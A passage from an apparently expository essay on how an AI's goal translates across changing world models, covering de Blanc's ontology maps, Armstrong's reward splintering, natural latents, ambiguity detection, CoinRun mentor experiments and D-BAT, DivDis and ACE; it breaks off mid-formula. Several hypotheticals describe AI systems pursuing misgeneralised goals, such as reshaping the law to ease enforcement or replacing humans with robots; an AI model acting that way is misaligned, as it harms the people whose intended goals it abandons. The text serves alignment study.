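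The loss also affects predictions. An agent that moves left from new cell 3 always arrives at new cell 2. If it made the prediction through the old model, it would give that outcome a probability of about 0.35 and give about 0.51 to arriving at the left end, which is impossible in one step. These errors do no harm as long as the agent plans with the new model and uses φ only to look up utilities, but they suggest that the two numbers in the middle column aren't very reliable.

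### A preference or a doubt?

Now change the goal, so that U gives 1 to old cell 3 and 0 to the others. With the same map, the new cells get the values

U∘φ = (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)

In the old corridor, "one step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end" described the same cell. In the new corridor, the first describes new cell 4 and the second describes new cell 3. The translation gives new cell 4 full value and new cell 3 about half.

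The value 0.496 could be a preference, meaning that a moment in new cell 3 is worth about half a moment in new cell 4. It could also be the probability that new cell 3 is the place the designers meant. Neither reading follows from the method. The search for φ minimised the disagreement between the two models' predictions, and that quantity doesn't include utility.

The number still affects what the agent does. This agent has to move at every step unless it is at an end, so in the old corridor it could be in cell 3 at most half the time, for an average utility of 0.5 per step. In the new corridor it can shuttle between cells 3 and 4, for an average of (0.496 + 1)/2 = 0.748, which is higher than the old maximum. An agent that valued only new cell 4 would do equally well shuttling between cells 4 and 5.

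The half-value happens to help here. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 spends half its time in each, which is the most it could do for either reading of the goal. But if the agent could also stand still, and the map came out the same, it would settle permanently in new cell 4. That would be worthless if the designers meant "two steps from the left end".

If 0.496 is a preference, the agent already knows what it wants. If it is a probability, the agent should be willing to give something up to find out which cell the designers meant. U∘φ returns a single number in both cases, so an agent that has only U∘φ can't tell whether it needs to find out. It would be safer to keep the two readings as separate utility functions until someone chooses between them.

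The small difference between 0.5 and 0.496 is probably not meaningful. Swapping left and right throughout both models, including in the actions and observations, leaves the models unchanged. Every map therefore has a mirror image that fits equally well, and in the mirror image of de Blanc's map, new cell 3 gets 0.503 of old cell 3 instead of 0.496.

### When several maps fit perfectly

A symmetric model can cause more trouble than this. Suppose an agent's old model has two rooms, A and B, which look identical from the inside. The agent can stay or switch rooms, and its goal is to be in room A. Its new model also has two identical rooms, 1 and 2, with the same two actions.

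One map matches room 1 with A and room 2 with B, and another matches room 1 with B and room 2 with A. Both reproduce every transition and observation exactly, so both have a total divergence of zero. However, the agent should be in room 1 under one map and in room 2 under the other. A 50:50 mixture of the two maps would make the agent indifferent between the rooms, but it fits worse because it predicts that an agent that stays where it is might end up in the other room.

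A better search would not help, since both maps are already perfect. De Blanc's requirement that names be irrelevant also rules out the most obvious way to choose between them. The agent might remember which room it started in, which could decide the choice, but the method compares only the two models' transitions and observations. It doesn't use the agent's history or its beliefs about where it is now.

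De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors change. Even without those problems, a close match between two models would not show that a goal has only one translation.

### Armstrong's generalised models

De Blanc's φ assigns every new state to old ones, so the translated goal always gives an answer. Armstrong wanted a formalism in which a goal could also fail to give one. He describes a model by three things:

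M = (F, E, Q)

F is the set of features. Each has a name and a set of possible values, and Armstrong allows a feature to take several values at once or none. White light, for instance, has many frequencies and no height. E is the set of environments the model covers, where an environment is a combination of feature values. Q is a probability distribution over these environments, used to infer some facts from others. In a model of an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. E contains ordinary conditions, and under Q any three of the features determine the fourth.

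A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) refines the old one if there is a function q from some of the new environments onto all the old ones, and Q* is at least as good as Q on the environments that q connects. For example, if the new model adds a feature for the volume that each gas's molecules take up, q drops that feature.

A reward function R on the old model can now have restatements in the new one (Armstrong calls them refactorings). A restatement is any R* for which

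R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

in every new environment e* that q covers. The formula resembles U∘φ, but q can leave new environments out. In those environments the equation says nothing, and different restatements can give different rewards. The reward splinters when the new model doesn't single out one natural restatement.

*Reward splintering for AI design* has a small example of each outcome. An AI talks to people, and after each conversation the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". The reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

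Suppose the AI adds a feature for whether the person was already in a good mood. The feature helps it predict clicks but gives it no reason to doubt that the reward is about the click. It is obvious how to restate the reward in the new model.

Now suppose the AI adds a feature for whether the person smiled. In its training data, smiles and happy clicks almost always occur together, so the reward could be about the click, the smile or some mixture. This ambiguity is still harmless, because an AI that maximises one also maximises the other. Then the AI meets people who smile and leave before the survey, and bored people who click at random. The reward has now splintered, because a smiling person who leaves early counts as a success if the reward is about smiles, but not if it is about clicks.

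More knowledge can also repair a splintered reward. Suppose an AI should make people happy and enforce the law, and the two goals never conflicted in its training data. When they do conflict, the AI doesn't know which matters more. It might later learn a feature for what its programmers approve of, and find that this feature explains both earlier rewards and still applies when the goals conflict.

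An AI can also cause the splintering itself. While the AI is too weak to change the law, a reward for enforcing it has a clear meaning. If the AI becomes powerful enough to influence the law, the same reward might favour a law that is easy to enforce.

Armstrong's formalism also shows a danger in translating a goal through a series of models. Suppose people train an AI to pick out red cubes from a collection of red cubes and blue eggs. Its first model includes only colour, so the goal becomes "pick out red things", which still has a clear meaning when the AI leaves the training room. Later the AI learns to notice shape, and "pick out red things" carries over easily into the new model. Each step had one natural restatement, but the resulting goal leaves out the requirement that the objects be cubes.

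But if the AI had gone straight from the training data to the model with both features, it would have found that "pick out cubes" fits just as well. The intermediate model hid this ambiguity. Armstrong therefore recommends that an AI compare each new model with the original training environment rather than with its own last translation. That seems to be good advice for de Blanc's method too, since an agent could easily compose a long series of maps.

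All of this depends on what "natural" means, and the word still has no exact definition. Armstrong later rewrote the formalism in category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. In this version, old and new environments can be linked in any pattern, provided that no set of environments on either side has more probability than the set linked to it on the other. He proved that a combined model of the linked pairs then always exists.

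However, the combined model need not be unique. Suppose there are two old environments and two new ones, each with probability ½, and every old one is linked to every new one. The combined model can put all the probability on either one-to-one pairing or spread it evenly over all four links. This is much the same ambiguity as in the two identical rooms. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* makes the more basic objection that we can learn little from the category until someone specifies what its objects and maps represent. That seems fair. The formalism gives us a clear way to state that a goal has splintered, but it doesn't determine which environments to link.

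### Concepts that any good model must contain

Designers could look for concepts that are sure to have a map between the old and new models, instead of searching for a map after the model has changed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those predictions with completely different latent variables. They prove when Alice can be sure that such a map exists, meaning that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

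The answer involves two conditions on a latent variable Λ (lambda).

- *Mediation*: once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that one part of the world reveals about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It satisfies redundancy because measuring any fairly large chunk of the gas gives the same temperature. It satisfies mediation because, once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about the motions in another chunk far enough away.

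The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must capture everything they have in common. If Alice can work out her variable from either part alone, it belongs to what the parts have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, since each trivially mediates. A guarantee that holds for every choice Bob could make must hold for these two, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

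The result also holds approximately, which matters because real concepts rarely meet either condition exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. (The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.) They imagine someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The same side usually wins both batches unless the coin is nearly fair. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the winner of the first. By their theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

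This is a stronger kind of result than de Blanc's, because it covers models that nobody has thought of yet. A scientist could in principle use it to check whether a concept will survive the next theory. But the theorem requires the agents to agree about X₁ and X₂, and an agent usually adopts a new model because its predictions are different. De Blanc's corridor doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent starting at the left end sees the right end after three moves in the old model and after four in the new one. The theorem applies only to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly.

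The argument above also doesn't settle which variable a goal was about. In the fluorescent tube, the electrons and the atoms have different temperatures, and each chunk of gas is enough to determine both. By that argument, any model that accounts for what the chunks have in common must also determine both. An agent with the goal "hold this region at 20 °C" could be sure of finding both temperatures in its new model, but it would still have to choose which one the goal refers to.

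### Which valued concepts might fail

A natural latent doesn't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only when some fact can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that fact. Wentworth and Lorell discuss gases, dice and coins, but don't test their conditions on things people value.

For a human concept to survive in an AI's model, redundancy matters more than mediation, because the argument needed only Alice's variable to be redundant, as long as Bob's mediated. The main test is whether someone could infer the concept from either of two separate parts of the world. A large war probably passes, because refugees, ruined towns and government budgets all show signs of it. Tree species probably pass too.

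A friend's happiness is more doubtful. If the friend writes cheerful letters while grieving, you can't tell from the letters alone how they feel. Facts that leave only one trace also fail. If a thief swaps the diamond in the vault for a perfect fake and deceives every camera, only the stone itself could show the difference. Another example is whether someone kept a promise that nobody else knew about. People care about all of these things, and often care most when there is little evidence.

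In Demski's example, depression may fail both conditions. If the symptoms reinforce one another directly, they remain related even among people who are equally depressed, so depression doesn't mediate between them. A single symptom, such as poor sleep, is also a weak guide to whether someone is depressed.

A concept that fails may still be translatable, because the AI's actual model may contain it even without a guarantee that every possible model would. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples, and that artificial neural networks seem to contain many recognisable concepts. This is good evidence that different minds often share concepts, but weaker evidence that they share any particular one, and the concepts that matter most for a goal may be unusual.

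Even when a translation must exist, someone has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and this is a large part of the pointers problem.

### Rescuing a utility function

Someone might know exactly how to translate a goal into a new model and still reject the translation. Suppose a species values warmth for its own sake, as people value their friends' happiness, and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of its members might conclude that nothing was ever really warm, and that this part of their values refers to nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues against this reaction in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*.

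He proposes a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y takes X's role in the utility function. For example, an agent that values heat and learns that heat is moving particles would value particles moving in that way, and would still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. De Blanc's U∘φ applies this rule implicitly, since it gives each new state the value of whatever old states correspond to it.

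Yudkowsky presents the rule as a claim about how people should value things, and physics can't prove such a claim. But someone who says "there is no such thing as heat" is also partly making a claim about values. They assume that heat would be worth having only if it were a basic ingredient of the universe, which physics doesn't show either.

Consistency can't settle the matter, because an agent that has lost all interest in warmth is as consistent as one that values the motion of particles. The first agent also has no wish to regain its interest. Yudkowsky's argument is for people who are still confused and have to choose. He appeals to their feeling that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. A diamond-making machine has no such feeling unless its designers provide it, so they would have to build in the default rule.

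The proposal also assumes that someone has already found out what X consists of. Heat is unusually easy, because people can picture how moving particles melt ice or warm a hand. Yudkowsky considers a harder case, in which the species had always treated the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single valuable thing. By default, both kinds keep their value. But once people know that the two are physically different, they might decide that they cared about only one of them, and the rule gives no criterion for when they should.

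Sometimes the new model has no good replacement for the old concept. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had built a moral theory on this, in which caloric was what made warmth good. It would be odd for them to start valuing electricity instead, even though it might be the nearest thing to such a fluid. Yudkowsky suggests going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory, and translating those into the new model.

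The ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, offers a similar case. Armstrong uses it as an example of model splintering in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview. An engineer who wanted clear light signals might have written the goal as "keep the ether undisturbed". That goal can't survive as written, because nothing in modern physics plays quite the same role as the ether. But light still exists, so the engineer's original purpose of getting clear signals can survive.

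To go back in this way, people need to know what they valued before they adopted the mistaken theory. That is easy enough for an engineer with a purpose in mind, but much harder for the family in Demski's example, who learned honesty and diligence together with their belief in ghosts.

Some moral theories don't depend on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky imagines a woman who believes in private property and realises that property is made of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges gases with the air. She could keep her theory with a few small repairs, and she might not feel helped by an AI that discarded it and started again from her basic feelings about ownership.

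Yudkowsky doesn't settle how many such theories an AI should preserve. One argument for discarding them is that people are very bad at building moral theories, so most existing ones are incoherent, evil or both. An argument for keeping them is that some of the values people prize most, such as rights for all thinking beings, are not present in babies. Opposition to slavery grew partly out of Christian beliefs about souls. If those beliefs were factual mistakes, an AI that undid every conclusion with a mistake in its history might undo the opposition to slavery too.

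He considers letting one person look at the outcome of each rule and report which is horrifying. He also raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people cared so little for a glorious death in battle, and so chosen the rule that people today would think was wrong.

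## Detecting that the goal no longer covers the situation

An agent needs a way to detect situations that its translated goal doesn't cover. Every situation is new in some way, even if only in its date, so the detector should respond only to novelty that is relevant to the goal.

### Novelty that matters to the goal

The first stage of Armstrong's 2026 programme on value generalisation is an AI that recognises when a situation goes beyond what its training about values covered, and then stops. Armstrong distinguishes being out of distribution, which happens all the time, from being out of distribution in a way that might matter to someone's values. He thinks an agent with this ability would already be worth selling, since it would stop when it was in danger of making a mistake.

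Suppose a company trains a chatbot to be supportive, and a user writes to it in slang newer than its training data. The text is unfamiliar, but the goal still applies. Another user writes in ordinary English, and over several weeks the chatbot's encouragement strengthens a delusion. (Armstrong gives "AI psychosis" as an example of something nobody had heard of a few years ago.) In training, supporting people nearly always did them good, but it harms this second user. A detector that looked for odd text would miss this case, although it would flag the slang.

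Someone who sees a strange new car is surprised but has no trouble deciding what to do. A doctor whose patient refuses a life-saving treatment may feel torn even after meeting many such patients. A system for detecting that a goal no longer covers the situation should respond to something more like being torn than being surprised.

The programme's second stage is working out which values and concepts are relevant to the new situation, so that the AI can ask a person a useful question. An AI probably has to do some of this to complete the first stage, because it can't judge that a new fact might matter without some idea of which values or concepts the fact might affect.

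### When the remaining hypotheses disagree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives an older formulation of the problem, called *inductive ambiguity identification*, a name taken from Soares and Fallenstein. A system that learns from examples should notice when the examples don't determine the right answer for a new case, and then ask the user.

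They illustrate it with a well-known parable. The US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well on so little data that the researchers become suspicious. They discover that every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told them a similar story about his own laboratory. A classifier there identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the air bubbles, because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days.

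Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect that its training data lacks pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days. One way to build it comes from active learning, which studies how systems can choose which examples to have labelled. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the training data well and requests labels for examples that those hypotheses classify differently. For instance, "American tanks are the ones in dim pictures" and "American tanks are the ones with this shape" give different answers for a picture of an American tank in sunshine. Labelling that picture rules out the hypothesis about brightness.

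In a simple case, this method never makes a mistake. Suppose the system has a list of n hypotheses, one of them is correct, and the user always answers correctly. The system answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks the user. Each reply eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it asks at most n − 1 times. This is an example of KWIK learning (short for "knows what it knows"), in which a learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times but must otherwise be right. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk about the same research agenda, discusses KWIK learning in its technical section on ambiguity.

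The guarantee holds only if the list includes the correct hypothesis. Otherwise, the hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer, and the system will accept it without asking. But if the list contains every possible rule, then for any new case it includes two rules that differ only on that case, so the system will ask about every new case. Designers therefore need a list that includes the intended concept but leaves out the bizarre ones, which is much the same problem as deciding which extensions of a goal are natural.

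Taylor and colleagues find a similar difficulty with Bayesian classifiers, which represent uncertainty about each of their variables. If a Bayesian tank classifier had a variable for how much the light level matters, its uncertainty would rise when it was shown an American tank in sunshine. Without that variable, its uncertainty would not rise, and choosing the right variables is hard in practice. Ordinary neural networks are worse because they tend to be overconfident even about cases unlike anything in their training.

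Most statistical guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. That assumption fails if the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American. Under a slightly weaker version of the same assumption, conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider this guarantee insufficient for systems in which a single error could be very serious.

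### Armstrong's measures of splintering

The tank classifier has a fixed set of variables, but an agent that learns more about the world can acquire new ones. Armstrong's 2020 post on model splintering extends the idea of disagreement to such an agent and includes several comparisons that could serve as an alarm. Some respond to a change in the world, some to a change in the agent's model, and some to both.

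His main measure compares the natural restatements of the training reward with one another. In the example of the AI that learned to pick out red cubes from a collection of red cubes and blue eggs, all the cubes in the training room contain palladium and all the eggs contain vanadium, but neither the AI nor its trainers know this. Later the AI learns about the metals and finds that many cubes in the wider world contain vanadium. A reward based on shape and a reward based on metal both fit the training data, but they give different results for these cubes, and the measure flags the difference.

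This measure can detect changes in both the model and the world, but it can detect changes in the world only through features the model has. If the AI never learns about metals, it can fill a warehouse with vanadium cubes without triggering an alarm. If it learns about metals but every cube it could encounter contains palladium, the measure also raises no alarm, and it shouldn't, because the ambiguity is harmless.

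Requiring rewards to agree exactly would be too strict. Armstrong imagines a world with a billion red cubes, a trillion blue eggs and one red cube covered in fur. Rewards for redness and smoothness disagree about that one object, so under a strict definition the goal would have splintered. He therefore suggests measuring the degree of disagreement and deciding how much to tolerate.

He applies the same test to single features. For example, he treats "total rest mass" from Newtonian physics as a reward that equals 1 when the mass has a certain value and 0 otherwise, and asks whether special relativity leaves one natural way to restate it. It doesn't, so the feature has splintered. A whole model splinters if at least one of its features does. This test can also respond to either kind of change, but it doesn't take the goal into account. An agent that only has to keep a room at 20 °C would still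 raise an alarm about rest mass when it learned relativity.

An AI can also compare the present situation with its training data. If Q(e) is the probability that the original model gave to situation e, then log Q(e) is high for familiar situations and very low for strange ones. This measure detects changes in the world but not in the model, because it uses only the old features and probabilities. Armstrong proposed including it in the reward. An AI that learned to tell happy humans from sad ones might replace them all with humanoid robots, since its training data contained no robots and "not a robot" never affected the reward. Penalizing unfamiliar situations would discourage this.

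Armstrong says the penalty is almost certainly too restrictive. If time is a feature, every moment after training ends is unfamiliar. He suggests that designers could let certain features, such as time, vary freely. That would work, but the designers would then have to specify which features don't matter to the goal, which is the distinction they wanted the alarm to make.

People can also compare the AI's categories with their own description of them. Suppose they think an image classifier recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They collect pictures with and without this pattern, and check that the pattern matches the classifier's "panda" category in training. If the classifier later labels a doctored picture as a gibbon when the pattern indicates a panda, the system flags a failure of interpretation. This can catch both kinds of change without people having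 to understand the classifier's own features. However, their description must be close to what they mean by "panda", because the system checks the classifier against that description.

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong later gave a numerical measure of how much the disagreement matters. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is higher if r fits the training data closely and is simple to express. Let m(r) be the highest expected score on r for an agent that pursued r alone. The measure is

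Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The left-hand term adds up the best scores the agent could get by pursuing each reward separately. The right-hand term is the best score it could get by pursuing their weighted mixture. The difference is what the agent loses by having to satisfy all the candidate rewards at once.

In CoinRun, the candidate rewards are "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". Suppose each gives a reward of 1 and has weight ½. On a level where the agent can do both, both terms equal 1 and the difference is zero. If the coin lies at the bottom of a pit with no way out, the agent can do only one. The left-hand term is still 1, but the right-hand term falls to ½, so the difference is ½. Here the world changed, but a change in the model can also raise the measure, by adding a new candidate reward or revealing that two old ones conflict.

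The measure has two weaknesses. First, a value of zero is reassuring only if the agent actually pursues the mixture. An agent that has settled on going right will still run past a coin it could easily have collected. Second, the measure is very sensitive to the weights, which fall exponentially with complexity in Armstrong's formula. If "get the coin" is more complex by five units, its weight is e⁻⁵ times that of "reach the right-hand end", or about 0.7%. On the level with the pit, the measure then falls from 0.5 to about 0.007, so an alarm with any ordinary threshold would not go off.

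### Too many alarms, or alarms too late

An alarm that goes off too often is hard to use. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 decisions a day, and two raise a real question about what its owner wants. An alarm that catches 90% of the real cases and goes off wrongly in 5% of the others will produce about 50 false alarms a day and fewer than two real ones. The owner will probably start approving requests without reading them, or raise the threshold until the alarm rarely goes off.

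The order of the questions matters too. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that has learned from examples which outcomes people like. It spends its second week asking the programmers about differences in elevation, and they lose interest long before it asks whether the human-shaped things need brains. Both questions are legitimate, since the training data settles neither. People obviously care more about brains than about elevation, but this may not be obvious to the system. Soares thinks there might be a compact rule for finding the most important ambiguities, though he leaves it as an open problem.

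Late alarms are harder to notice. The agent acts confidently on the wrong goal and asks for help only when something it expected doesn't happen. To detect this, its developers have to look at when it asks rather than how often, because it may ask about as often as they planned.

Spurious correlations also interfere with novelty detectors. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) divides what a classifier can learn into features of the object and features of its surroundings, and explains theoretically why relying on the surroundings leads to high detection error. For instance, a detector that used the tank classifier's learned features to decide what is normal might accept a sunny picture of a tractor as an ordinary Soviet tank.

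### CoinRun agents with a mentor

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can avoid goal misgeneralisation by asking for help. The researchers trained the agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a separate mentor on levels where the coin could be anywhere, both with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then tested the agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that time step. A run earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and nothing otherwise. Asking for help did not lower the score, but the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking.

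At each step the agent assigns a probability to every possible action. Trinh and colleagues first used these probabilities to decide when it should ask. They tried five signals, including the probability of the most likely action and the entropy of all the probabilities. They set the thresholds using ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than it had been in 80% of the steps on those levels.

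That threshold would make the agent ask in 20% of steps on ordinary levels. On the altered levels, the agent asked at rates very close to those expected on ordinary levels, so it seems to have been no more uncertain overall, even though its goal no longer matched the intended one.

The agent always did better with help than without it, even when it asked very rarely, and the five signals worked about equally well. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became uncertain only when it reached the wall and the level failed to end as expected.

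Uncertainty about actions is a poor sign of uncertainty about goals. An agent trained to go right can assign a high probability to jumping over the next obstacle, and a coin on the obstacle doesn't make the jump any less suitable for going right. Its action probabilities measure uncertainty about how to pursue the goal it has. The agent may never have represented another goal, in which case these probabilities can't reflect a conflict between goals.

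Trinh and colleagues next looked for unusual observations using Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what normal data look like and gives a high score to anything that looks very different. One version examined the game image, and another examined the agent's internal representation of it, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. The version that used the internal representation clearly outperformed the signals based on action probabilities, while the version that used the raw image barely did. The image may have been less useful because the coin takes up very few pixels.

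However, an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly outperformed all the methods based on action probabilities and roughly matched those based on observations. It probably did well because it asked early and often enough for the mentor to guide it to the coin before the agent passed it. Most of the benefit in the experiment therefore seems to have come from having a mentor rather than from the alarms.

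To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the altered levels. At each step, a controller decided whether the agent or the mentor would act. Both controllers did far better than any other method, so the other methods could improve a lot. Neither controller could be used in practice, since developers can't normally train on situations they failed to foresee.

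The controller that saw the game image called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's internal representation called the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, usually near a ledge. Many of the coins were on ledges, so calling near ledges was a good strategy for a controller that couldn't see coins.

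Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin. In training, the agent could earn every reward without detecting the coin. If they are right, no alarm based only on this representation could detect that the coin had moved. Armstrong's main measure would fail too, because no restatement of the reward within a model that lacks coins could mention them.

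The evidence that the agent does not represent the coin is indirect. A controller that found a good strategy based on ledges had little reason to look for coins, so it might have ignored available information about them. Training a probe to locate the coin from the agent's activations would be a more direct test. The experiment also covers only one game and one training algorithm, and larger models trained on varied data may represent far more than their rewards require. But the experiment shows that an agent can have a working uncertainty signal and still run past the object it was meant to reach.

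*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that plan by proposing targets for themselves. An estimator, which can reject bad targets, estimates whether and how the agent can reach each one. The paper treats rejecting invalid targets as a way of reducing goal misgeneralisation. The estimator should help when an agent proposes something impossible. It would help less in CoinRun, where the right-hand end is easy to reach and is a mistaken target only because the designers wanted the coin.

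### Failures that averages hide

Developers may also try to detect trouble from outside the system by measuring how well it performs in a new setting. Across many standard tests, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". They often take it to mean that few correlations in practice improve accuracy in the original setting but reduce it elsewhere.

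*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern can result from averaging over very different cases. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A at the hospital that trained them. At a second hospital, 40% of the patients belong to a group on which A scores 70% and B scores 94%. On the other 60% of patients, A scores 60% and B scores 50%. B still looks better overall, with about 68% to A's 64%, although it is worse for most of the patients.

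According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models for diagnosing chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another. Their average performance at the second hospital was high enough to hide these failures.

Salaudeen and colleagues used an algorithm called OODSelect to find groups of related cases on which higher accuracy in the original setting predicts lower accuracy in a new one. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tested them on data from another. The algorithm then searched the new data for examples that the most accurate models tended to get wrong. In widely used tests, some of the groups it found made up more than half of the data from the new setting.

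A search through a large test set would find some examples with this property by chance, so it matters that the members of each group had something recognisable in common. According to MIT, the researchers also separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, so that they would not mistake hard cases for evidence of a spurious correlation.

An alarm for splintered goals could likewise have a good average detection rate and still miss one kind of situation almost every time, such as conversations with users whose delusions grow with encouragement. Developers could look for such groups with a method like OODSelect, but only in cases where they already know the right answers. The X-ray study needed correct diagnoses for the patients at the second hospital, so its method can show which groups a model has failed on but can't be used to flag a patient who hasn't been diagnosed yet.

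## Producing rival extensions of the goal

An agent must have two readings of its goal to notice that they conflict. Taylor and colleagues' method starts from a list of hypotheses, but ordinary training leaves a network with just one. The CoinRun agent ran past coins without becoming less certain, probably because nothing in its network corresponded to "get the coin". Developers therefore need a way to produce the rival readings.

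More ordinary training won't produce rival extensions of the goal if the spurious correlation is complete. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels, where every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background would both get every photo right. A photo of a cow in the desert would distinguish them, but the training set has none.

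Similar problems occur in real data. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier can do well on this collection by detecting the tubes, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

Training still settles on one reading, usually the simplest. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. When they then gave the digits random colours, the network's accuracy was 12.3%, barely above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. It had learned the colours and almost nothing about the shapes. Training several networks from different random starting points doesn't help much, because they all favour the same simple feature.

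The usual remedy is to collect new examples without labels, such as photos from the places where the classifier will be used. Developers then train two or more classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but give different answers on some of the new ones. If the new photos include cows on sand and camels on grass, an animal classifier and a background classifier will disagree about them. A person can choose between the finished classifiers later, perhaps with a handful of labels.

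The three best-known methods of this kind minimise the same sort of total:

loss on the labelled examples + weight × penalty on the unlabelled examples

They differ in the penalty, and so in how much disagreement they reward.

### Opposition or independence

Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT, for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training". It trains the first network in the ordinary way and then holds it fixed while it trains a second. For each unlabelled example, the second network pays the penalty

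−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to label 1. The expression in brackets is the probability that they would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The penalty is zero when they are certain to disagree and infinite when they are certain to agree, so D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled example. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both networks at once, but found this unstable.

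The method provably works in a simplified case. Suppose colour and shape each predict the label perfectly in training, and the first network uses only colour. If the unlabelled data contain colours and shapes in new combinations, the second network has the lowest loss when it uses only shape.

But maximal disagreement doesn't always produce a new concept. Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about everything while using the same feature. For example, a second classifier could treat grass as a sign of a cow in photos like the training ones and as a sign of a camel in the new ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method similarly introduces another shortcut if telling the new data from the old is easier than learning a second feature.

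Lee and colleagues therefore aim for statistical independence, which means that knowing one classifier's answer gives no information about the other's. Their method, DivDis, uses a single network with several output branches, or *heads*, each of which acts as a classifier. For every pair of heads it minimises the mutual information

I = Σ P(a, b) log( P(a, b) / (P₁(a) P₂(b)) )

The sum runs over the possible pairs of answers. P(a, b) is the average probability, over the unlabelled examples, that the first head gives answer a and the second gives answer b. P₁(a) and P₂(b) are the corresponding averages for each head alone. The result is zero if the heads are independent and high if they always agree or always disagree. An optional term keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, because a head that gave every new photo the same label would also be independent of the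 others.

### Selective disagreement

The most recent of the three methods, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), comes from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which describes it as "patent pending". Two of the paper's authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work for Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, so they have a commercial interest in the results, although the lead author is at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

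ACE also trains several heads on the labelled examples. The heads differ slightly from the start because their initial weights are random. ACE finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them. It applies no penalty to the other unlabelled examples.

The loss has two parts, L = L_S + L_T. The first covers the labelled (source) data:

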